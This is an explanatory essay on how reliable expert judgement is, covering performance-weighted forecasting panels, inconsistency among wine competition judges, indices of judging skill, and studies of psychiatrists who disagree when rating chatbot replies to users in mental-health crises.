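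Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's program and applied it to 33 newer studies with 7 to 17 test questions each. They set the weights using about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible choice of that 80%. The weighted panel had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Its score on the questions held back for testing was typically 1.4 times that of the equal-weight panel, down from 3.4 times when the same questions both set and tested the weights.

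Cooke and colleagues have since extended the analysis to 49 studies, including those 33, and found that the weighted panel did better than the equal-weight panel in 42. Its advantage comes from giving narrower ranges. It was less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 on questions not used to set the weights, against 0.54 for the equal-weight panel. They consider this loss modest and more than offset by the extra information in the narrower ranges. Many of these tests cover only two or three questions at a time, too few to measure calibration well, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

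A user who wants the most trustworthy range might therefore reasonably choose equal weights, while one who needs a range narrow enough to act on might prefer performance weights. The effect of performance weighting also varies between studies. It multiplied the combined score by about 7.5 in a study of human error among flight crews, but cut it by more than half in a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, who tried the method on ecological judgements, concluded that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance, and that the method's main merit is showing which combination best represents the uncertainty.

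Someone who wants only a single best estimate gets most of the benefit just by asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle values typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Errors from equal weighting were therefore only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting.

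The newest comparison, by Rongen and colleagues, uses the same 49 studies. Weighted panels were better calibrated than equally weighted ones on four of the five measures. The fifth measure doesn't detect guesses that are consistently too high or too low, and it gives better scores to ranges that are too wide. But the researchers scored each panel on the same questions they had used to set its weights, so the comparison doesn't add evidence about new questions.

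Cooke and colleagues used a different test to check whether experts differ in skill. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers to each test question among the panel 1,000 times, so that every "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. If the experts differed only by luck, a real panel should score about the same as its scrambled versions. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, so in most panels an expert who does well on some test questions will probably also do better than the other experts on similar questions.

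### From test questions to the unknown quantity

All this evidence concerns how well performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. But the model is meant to judge quantities that nobody has measured, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by the end of the century. Colson and Cooke accept that a true test of the weights is therefore seldom possible. Researchers could check whether smoke readers' skill carried over to a working plant by putting a meter in the stack, but they can't yet measure the sea level at the end of the century.

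Experts' performance on test questions may not carry over to questions with unknown answers, because the test questions cannot be a random sample of all the questions that matter. They must have answers that somebody has measured or soon will, so they tend to concern the past or the near future, under conditions that people have already observed. The unknown quantity is often unknown because it lies far in the future or depends on conditions that have never occurred. An expert may be excellent at estimating last year's snowfall and poor at predicting how an ice sheet collapses, as Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise would suggest. Cooke and colleagues concede that if something particular to the test questions caused the differences between experts, the results "might not extend to the variables of interest".

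The scrambling test makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the differences, but it can't show that the same skill applies to estimating the unknown quantity. Weighting the experts also doesn't protect against an error the whole panel shares, such as a faulty theory of how ice flows, if no test question depends on it.

The choice of test questions can also change experts' weights greatly. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these sets. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to the whole panel's weight depending on which three questions were left out, so a different but equally sensible set of questions could have let a different expert determine the panel's answer.

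Still, the test is more informative than the seeded scripts that exam boards use, because it checks experts against facts rather than the opinions of senior colleagues. If an expert is badly overconfident about quantities that others have measured, that is a good reason to doubt their ranges for quantities that nobody has measured.

### Whether calibration can be taught

The classical model is used to select experts, not to improve them. Cooke writes that a client wants people who don't need to learn from the exercise. He mentions only anecdotal evidence that experts with more training in probability get better at widening their ranges on questions they know less about.

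*Training for Calibration* (1980), by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, reports two training experiments. In the first, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. For each question, they chose one of two answers and stated how likely it was to be right. After each session they got detailed feedback on how their stated probabilities compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had the same result.

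The skill carried over modestly to easier and harder questions, to other subjects and to questions with four possible answers. It did not carry over to telling European from American handwriting, or to giving ranges like those in Cooke's model. People who had learned to say 70% when they were right 70% of the time still gave poor ranges for unknown quantities, even though both tasks require honesty about uncertainty. A client who wants better ranges should probably train experts to give ranges.

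Larger trials came from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the 2010s. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on political and economic events, and randomly assigned some of them to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.

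The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens scores 0.4², or 0.16. To score 10% better, the forecaster would have needed to say 62%. The effect on any one forecast is therefore small, but it took few resources to achieve and applied to new questions about real events, which are a harder test than another general-knowledge quiz.

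A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score also improves when forecasters get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Part of the gain could have come from that. In Cooke's rain example, a rule from the same family ranked the badly calibrated forecaster first. The tournament's questions were also resolved fairly quickly, so the trial does not show whether training helps with questions that stay open for decades.

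The project also selected people by their results. According to Colson and Cooke, it picked its "superforecasters" from a pool of more than 3,000 and in effect gave the other 98% no weight. Panels of scientists and engineers can't be as selective because, as Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* points out, they don't have thousands of experts or years of data.

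## Wine judges tested with repeated samples

No measurement or later event shows that a wine deserved a Gold medal, so nobody could write test questions like Cooke's for wine judges. But a competition can test their consistency by serving them the same wine more than once without telling them. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery, did this at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008.

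### Three glasses from one bottle

G. M. "Pooch" Pucilowski ran the State Fair's wine competition for 26 years and describes its procedure in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019). Small panels of judges tasted in silence. Each judge gave a wine no award, a Bronze, a Silver or a Gold, with an optional plus or minus, and this became a score between 80 and 100. A clerk recorded the score before the panel discussed the wine. The judges knew the grape variety but not the region or the price.

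Hodgson tested about 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of about 30 wines that included three glasses poured from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences in score. In his 2008 paper, he reported that a judge's scores for the same wine typically varied by about 4 points in either direction, so a wine that got 90 the first time might get 86 or 94 the next.

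The Los Angeles Times' *Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds* (2009) reported that only 10% of judges consistently scored a repeated wine within one medal band. Roughly another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a Bronze and a Gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

Even the consistent judges may have been lucky, because Hodgson found that those who were consistent one year were ordinary the next. If 7 of 70 judges pass by luck, fewer than one of the seven should pass again the following year, on average. If they have a lasting skill, most should pass again. But with so few judges to follow, Hodgson could easily have missed modest differences between them.

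Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned the idea into a formal test and calculated how often a judge would pass it by luck. That chance depends heavily on what counts as a similar score. If a judge picks one of the four awards at random for each of three glasses, all three awards will match 6% of the time, but they will span no more than two neighbouring awards 34% of the time. When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry.

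In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement, and suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. Fewer than 30% of judges did so, both in his own study and in an Australian study by Gawel and Godden. The threshold is a convention, like other kappa thresholds.

### The same wines at 13 competitions

Hodgson (2009) looked at more than 4,000 wines entered in 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a Gold, but 84% of these also received no award in another competition. Winning a Gold at one competition did not make a wine any more likely to win one at another.

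Chance alone can produce a figure like the 47%. If every competition gave Gold to a random 10% of its entries, a wine entered in six of them would win at least one Gold 47% of the time.

The Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* reports that the results came from 2003 and that one competition organiser dismissed them as "hogwash". A more useful objection is that competitions have different standards. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares five leading international competitions, of which two give medals to 30% of entries and three to between 71% and 83%. A score of 90 earns a Gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a Silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain.

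Differences in strictness could explain why a wine wins Gold at a lenient competition and nothing at a strict one, but not why winning Gold at one competition was unrelated to winning it at another. If the competitions all ranked wines in the same order and differed only in the standard they required for Gold, every wine that won Gold at the strictest would also win Gold at any other it entered.

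### Tired judges, similar wines and personal taste

Much of the criticism of wine competitions concerns judges' working conditions. A former judge at European contests, responding to Goode's article about the 13 competitions, *Are wine competitions reliable?* (2009), said that after 20 young, unoaked Chardonnays "they all taste the same". He added that by the end of a session judges typically had 45 to 60 seconds for their assessment. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) lists other reasons a repeated wine might get a different score, including flavours carried over from the previous glass and how long the wine has been exposed to air.

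These explanations may well be right, but they don't make the medals any more trustworthy, because judges award medals under the same conditions. They matter more for predicting whether the same people would judge well in a calmer setting.

Similarity between the wines only partly excuses inconsistent scoring. A judge who can't tell 20 Chardonnays apart could give them all the same score and be perfectly consistent. If the judge spreads the scores out anyway, the differences are noise. Still, similarity does lower statistics such as kappa, just as the pile of similar essays lowered the examiners' intraclass correlation. A judge who does badly on near-identical wines may do better on a more varied set.

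Charles Metcalfe, co-chairman of the International Wine Challenge, replied to Goode's post that the competition limits flights to 15 wines and has every medal winner tasted at least three times. Goode, one of its panel chairs, had some confidence that Hodgson's findings would not apply there. Neither gave results from repeated samples, which another reader suggested using to check whether the findings applied.

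Tim Atkin, another co-chair, asked how expert the poor performers really were (The Joseph Report blog, 2013). Many of those who failed in Hodgson and Cao's study had long careers, which partly answers his question. According to Goode's website, Wine Anorak, people do pass the blind-tasting part of the Master of Wine exam, and the Australian Wine Research Institute finds some tasters who are very good and consistent. But a competition can't tell from this which of its own judges are among them.

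Atkin also argued that tasting is subjective and therefore not a science. If judges only report what they like, two who disagree may both be right. Pucilowski similarly told his judges, "you can never be wrong about a wine you like". This defends disagreement between judges, but Hodgson compared each judge's own scores for the same wine. Someone who likes heavily oaked Chardonnay should like it in all three glasses. If one glass gets a Silver and another gets nothing, the scores are a poor guide even to that judge's own taste, unless that taste changed during the flight. Bodington's *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (2017) accordingly treats chance as a separate part of a rating, alongside what judges share and what is peculiar to each.

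In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) examined the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings were strongly correlated, but those of about 10% were indistinguishable from random ones. The method compares judges with one another, so a few of these judges may have had consistent but unusual tastes.

Bodington's 2023 review reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. If a typical correlation is 0.5, the average scores of two panels of four should correlate at about 0.8. Such strong agreement is hard to reconcile with the finding that medals were unrelated across competitions. Judges may agree mainly about bad wines, as Hodgson's finding about disliked wines suggests, while gold medals depend on how they score the best ones. Judges on the same panel also taste from the same bottles,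 perhaps in the same order, so they share influences that a panel at another competition does not.

### What a repeated sample can show

The State Fair used to require its judges to pass an exam that tested their consistency. Pucilowski doubted that any exam could show whether someone was a good judge. After eight to ten years of testing, he concluded that judges, himself included, were "NOT that consistent". The fair has since dropped the exam.

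A judge who reverses 20% of yes-or-no verdicts on a second tasting can be right at most 90% of the time across the two tastings, because one verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge's consistent verdicts may all be wrong.

A judge with no skill can also pass by giving every wine a Silver. Pucilowski noticed that judges who gave only Bronzes and Silvers were never far from the rest of the panel, and he took this as the sign of a poor judge.

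### Telling wines apart as well as repeating scores

Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed an index that catches the judge who always gives Silver. They argued that an expert must be able to tell different items apart as well as treat similar items alike. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeats

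With numerical scores, discrimination is usually the variance of the judge's average scores for the items, multiplied by the number of repeats. Inconsistency is the variance of the judge's scores for each item, averaged across the items. In the table, four invented judges each score three wines twice.

| Judge | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
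| A | 85, 87 | 90, 92 | 95, 97 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| B | 82, 90 | 87, 95 | 92, 100 | 50 | 32 | 1.6 |
| C | 90, 92 | 92, 90 | 91, 91 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| D | 95, 97 | 90, 92 | 85, 87 | 50 | 2 | 25 |

A judge who scored many wines at random would have a CWS of about 1, so B has shown little skill. C gives every wine a Silver, so C would pass a test of repetition but has a CWS of 0. A and D both score 25, although they rank the wines in opposite orders. If D rewards sweetness and wine 1 is the sweetest, D is applying a wrong rule consistently, and the index can't show that the rule is wrong.

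Researchers have checked CWS on tasks with correct answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a mark from several distances, and the researchers calculated each golfer's CWS from how far the ball rolled, ignoring where the mark was. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.68 with the golfers' ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. CWS therefore reflects some skill, at least when everyone is aiming at the same target, which may not be true of wine judges.

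### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Some statistical models estimate each judge's accuracy from the verdicts alone. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a standard method for estimating doctors' error rates when several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the true answers. Statisticians call this a latent-class model, because every item belongs to a class, such as faulty or sound, that nobody observes directly.

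The calculation starts with a guess at each item's class, such as the majority verdict. The computer works out how often each judge would be wrong if these guesses were right. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three equally good judges say whether each of a large number of wines has a certain fault. Half of the wines have it, and each pair of judges agrees on 68% of the wines. Let a be a judge's accuracy, and assume that it is the same for faulty and sound wines. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

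agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If each judge is right 80% of the time, two judges agree at a rate of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An accuracy of 20% gives the same rate, because judges who are usually wrong also tend to agree with each other. Concluding that the accuracy is 80% therefore requires assuming that the judges do better than chance.

The same reasoning can identify the best judge. If judges A and B agree on 74% of the wines, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies above 50% that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. Two judges would not be enough, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same agreement rate.

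All of this depends on the errors being independent. Once we know whether a wine is faulty, one judge's mistake must tell us nothing about whether another judge will make the same one. Suppose instead that all three judges go by a smell that is present in 75% of the faulty wines and 25% of the sound ones. Each judge is right about the smell 80% of the time, with independent errors, so each pair still agrees on 68% of the wines. But a judge is right about the fault only if both the judge and the smell are right, or both are wrong:

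accuracy = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

The verdicts would show the same pattern as before, so the accuracy calculated from the model would again be 80%. The table shows the results for panels of different sizes.

| What the judges go by | Agreement of each pair | Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault itself | 68% | 80% | 90% | Almost 100% |
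| A smell that is right 75% of the time | 68% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| A smell unrelated to the fault | 68% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With more judges, a statistician can sometimes spot a group whose members make the same mistakes, but detecting a mistake that every judge makes takes outside evidence. Organisers could, for example, add a measured amount of the compound that causes cork taint to some glasses and mix these into the flights. About 100 glasses, half of them tainted, would usually be enough to distinguish a judge who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 65%. But this would test only whether judges can detect a fault, not whether they can tell which of two sound wines is better.

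Wine judges seem to share biases. Bodington's review describes an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. In Pucilowski's early years at the State Fair, panels knew which region their wines came from. One panel tasted 30 to 40 Cabernets from the Napa Valley and gave no Golds, apparently because the judges expected so much of Napa wines. The judges agreed with one another, but their agreement partly reflected Napa's reputation. Pucilowski stopped telling judges the region.

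### When consensus can stand in for truth

Competitions treat the panel's verdict as the right answer. This is reasonable if a medal only means that experienced tasters tend to like a wine, provided the panel represents other experienced tasters. The results from the 13 competitions suggest that it often doesn't. Using medals to predict what shoppers will enjoy also requires the much bigger assumption that judges and shoppers have similar tastes.

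A medal may instead be meant to show that a wine is better in some way that doesn't depend on who drinks it. A consensus is then good evidence only if the judges have shown on similar cases that they can recognise this quality, and if they don't all make the same mistakes. When the researchers ranked the golfers by how close their shots came to the group's average distance, the ranking correlated at 0.89 with their ranking by accuracy, a higher correlation than with CWS. But if all but one of the golfers had misjudged a slope, the one who read it correctly would have looked like the worst.

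Consensus becomes circular when a judge's score counts only if it is close to the others. De Nicolò and Dubois describe an International Organisation of Vine and Wine rule that requires competitions to discard any score more than seven points from the panel's average. Suppose five judges give a wine 80, 82, 84, 84 and 95. The average is 85, which was enough for a Silver under the organisation's 2021 thresholds. The rule removes the 95 whether or not the fifth judge was right, so the average falls to 82.5 and the wine gets a Bronze.

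Choosing judges can be circular too. Pucilowski encouraged judges to change their scores after hearing the others', and he would not invite back anyone who stubbornly refused. This practice makes judges agree more closely whether or not they get better at judging wine. The exam for X-ray readers carries a similar risk, because it admits doctors who match the experts. Testing judges with repeated samples avoids this problem, because a judge's result doesn't depend on what the rest of the panel thinks.

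## Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

Developers rarely learn what someone thinking about suicide did after reading a chatbot's reply, so they ask clinicians to rate such replies. They use the ratings to train language models, build filters for unsafe content and compare models. Like wine judges, the clinicians have no answer key, but their mistakes could lead to someone's death.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested how closely clinicians agree on this task. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or punishing behaviour typical of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varying how ill the user seemed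 and how openly the user described the problem.

The psychiatrists first held a 90-minute calibration session to align their use of the scale. They went through the rubric (the written criteria for each score), practised on examples from outside the 360, and discussed their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

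### How far the psychiatrists agreed

The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha for each factor. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The last three columns give each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
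| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

"Boundaries" means how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and says when to see a professional. Psychiatrist A's average rating on this factor was 1.69 points higher than C's, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

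Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative because one judge is stricter than the others. If two judges gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though no judge rated any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' scores tended weakly to rise and fall together. The negative alpha therefore comes more from C's stricter standard than from opposite opinions of particular replies.

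The ICC the researchers used also counts a fixed difference in strictness between raters as error. If B's scores on boundaries were about as spread out as A's, ignoring this difference would raise the ICC to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. The researchers measured it as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44 points, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD (0.46) and most about hallucinations (0.60), suicidal thoughts (0.60) and self-harm (0.57). Disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations than for the other two, although the paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm first.

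These differences are modest, and each subject had only 36 replies. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Ten subjects make 45 possible pairs, so if the researchers chose this pair after seeing the results, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The replies about ADHD may also have been more alike, which would give the psychiatrists less to disagree about.

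### Three clinical outlooks

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless replies even if they offered little help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another and the chatbot has no information about how isolated its user is.

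Because of this uncertainty, C thought a chatbot must say outright that it is an AI and not a professional, and gave high marks on boundaries only to replies that did so. A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible in psychiatric practice, and conclude that the disagreement is principled rather than a measurement error that better calibration could remove.

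### Principle or error

The conclusion is at least partly convincing for boundaries. A and C could agree about everything a reply contains but disagree about what a chatbot owes its users, and rereading the reply would not resolve that disagreement.

The researchers also argue from the direction of the disagreement. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, which random slips would not produce. This rules out noise as the main cause, but not bias. Two of the doctors who read the Zimbabwean miners' X-rays also differed almost entirely in one direction, and that didn't show that they had different philosophies of lung disease. A consistent difference can come from a principle, a habit or a different reading of the scale.

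Part of the gap on boundaries may come from the rubric. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the absence of overstepping. If the researchers had asked about disclaimers and overstepping separately, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed more often, and any remaining disagreement would have been easier to interpret.

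Other factors are largely factual. On likelihood of harm, a 4 means a 1–20% chance that the user would act on harmful content, and a 3 means 21–50%. Two psychiatrists who give different scores for the same user can't both be right. B pointed out that they might be imagining different users, but the researchers could reduce that problem by describing the user. Correctness depends mainly on clinical evidence, yet its ICC was the same as empathy's. If differences in outlook were the main cause of disagreement, correctness should have had a higher ICC, unless nearly all the replies were about equally correct.

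A halo effect may also have influenced some scores. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk.

The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem because they took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been justifying their scores rather than describing how they reached them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, when they tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Adding an expert's written criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts had written these criteria after scoring, and the researchers suspect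 that some were rationalisations, though their method may simply have made poor use of the extra text.

It is also easy to find an outlook that seems to explain a rater's scores. In the rubric used by Jafari and colleagues, a 5 on the two harm factors means no harm. C gave the highest scores on these factors, and so rated the replies as safer than the other raters did. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the replies as the most dangerous, and they consider this consistent with C's strictness elsewhere.

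The psychiatrists' backgrounds don't predict the pattern well either. A and B gave the same theoretical orientation, "biopsychosocial", yet A scored higher than B about three times as often as the reverse. The split between B and C was more even overall, although C's orientation was also cultural. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from that of the individual. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook and have them state their outlook before seeing any replies. If the disagreement comes from differences in outlook, psychiatrists who share one should agree more with each other than with the rest.

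No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent each one was. Their disagreements would reflect stable views if they repeated nearly all their scores a month later, but much of the disagreement would be noise if they differed from their own earlier scores as much as from their colleagues'. Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. They don't say how many scores were compared, and their percentages would fit as few as eight.

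Most of the replies were similarly harmless, which probably lowered the ICCs too. If their severity of harm had varied twice as widely and the psychiatrists had disagreed just as much, the ICC would have been 0.48 instead of 0.186. But the similarity of the replies can't explain why the psychiatrists' average scores were so far apart.

Longer training might help, which Jafari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations but deny in their conclusion. They worry that long discussion would make experts adopt a shared view, so that the ratings would measure conformity instead of independent judgement. Whether this is a problem depends on what the experts discuss. Agreeing on which score to give a reply without a disclaimer only settles what the numbers mean, but agreeing that every reply needs a disclaimer may hide a real difference of opinion.

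Exam boards' experience suggests that training would reduce the psychiatrists' disagreements but not eliminate them. Researchers could check this by having the psychiatrists rate new examples after each training session and seeing which disagreements persist.

### Agreement on diagnoses

Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses. In trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). Kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, according to Jafari and colleagues. The psychiatrist Florian Seemüller, in a collection of colleagues' views titled *DSM-5*, lists 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. *The Evolution of the Classification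 of Psychiatric Disorders* gives only 0.28 for major depression. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called the reliability of this diagnosis "obviously a problem".

Psychiatrists also disputed what counts as good agreement. David Kupfer, who led the revision of the manual, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had shown good to very good reliability. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, objected to accepting values that are considered unreliable in other fields of medicine, noting that researchers studying skin lesions in children had described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as poor.

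All the ICCs for chatbot replies are close to the figure for depression or below it. The psychiatrists who rated the replies had an easier task in one respect, because they all read the same words, while a patient may tell two interviewers different things. But the clinicians in the field trials could ask questions, and their patients probably differed more than the replies did.

Agreement on depression can be much higher when the interview is standardised. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder, in 60 people who were each interviewed twice. *Navigating young minds*, which tested a standard interview for children, reports 0.73 to 0.84 for various disorders, though from very few cases.

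### Questions on which experts agree

Other studies of emotional support suggest that agreement depends heavily on what the raters have to decide. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two raters from a university counselling programme score 60 of a language model's replies to Reddit posts. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing (comforting the person), 0.69 for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and 0.40 for endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what was to blame).

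These figures are uncertain because there were so few replies, and the 95% confidence interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64. But the researchers chose replies with both high and low endorsement, so a lack of variety probably doesn't explain the low figure for endorsing. Raters can recognise soothing from sentences that name a feeling or offer reassurance, but to recognise endorsing they must decide which claims about someone else's motives are unproven and whether the reply treats them as fact.

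Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar pattern. Three experts answered 21 questions about supportive text conversations. Their median kappa was 0.58, much better agreement than the psychiatrists reached. A longer calibration session can't be the reason, because the experts had little or no training for the task. The table shows some of the highest and lowest results from the three studies. Figures for Kumar and colleagues are medians for three pairs of experts, and figures for Jafari and colleagues are ICCs.

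| Study | What the experts rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Giving practical advice | 0.77 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |
| Chi and colleagues | Soothing | 0.80 |
| Chi and colleagues | Endorsing | 0.40 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Active listening | 0.295 |
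| Jafari and colleagues | Boundaries | 0.087 |

Experts tend to agree more when they can point to evidence in the text, such as a piece of advice or a question to the person, than when they have to infer what the writer understood or intended. There are exceptions. The experts' median kappa on whether a reply was easy to understand was only 0.28, perhaps because almost all the replies were. Disclaimers are also easy to spot, but the psychiatrists' rubric scored them together with overstepping.

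Lin and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their model matched an expert's exact score about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and how specific a proposal was, but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. They suggest that judgements are easier to reproduce when the evidence is in the proposal, but they also list market size among the qualities that often require outside knowledge. Random guessing would match more than 4% of scores on any scale of up to 20 points, so the model's bias must explain part of the difference. The study also compared each expert with a model, so it doesn't show that experts agreed more on some qualities than on others.

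Experts may agree with each other and still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues included questions about how a reply would make the person feel, such as understood or cared for. On these questions, the experts' median kappas with each other were between 0.55 and 0.65. For six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had sought support, and the experts' median kappa with those ratings was only 0.11. Untrained online workers did better, at 0.33. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers and the support-seekers both inflated their ratings to seem kind, which would overstate how closely they agreed. Still, the experts' agreement with each other was poor evidence that they knew how the person felt.

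Jafari and colleagues cite a combined analysis of earlier studies in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Three psychiatrists could therefore agree on which replies would endanger a suicidal person and still often be wrong.

### Averaging, adjudicating or keeping the disagreement

A developer with three different scores for a reply usually averages them, which reduces random error. The three psychiatrists' average scores had ICCs of 0.22 to 0.56, compared with 0.09 to 0.30 for single scores. If the same people rate every reply, a uniformly strict rater lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change their order. As with essays, uniform strictness also doesn't affect which of two replies a rater prefers, and developers often use such preferences to train language models. The fixed differences between psychiatrists may therefore matter less for that kind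 of training than for a safety test in which replies must reach a certain score.

An average can describe something that no rater saw. If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer. The result also depends on who is on the panel. Two psychiatrists with A's average and one with C's would give a mean of 3.3, while two with C's and one with A's would give 2.7. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk.

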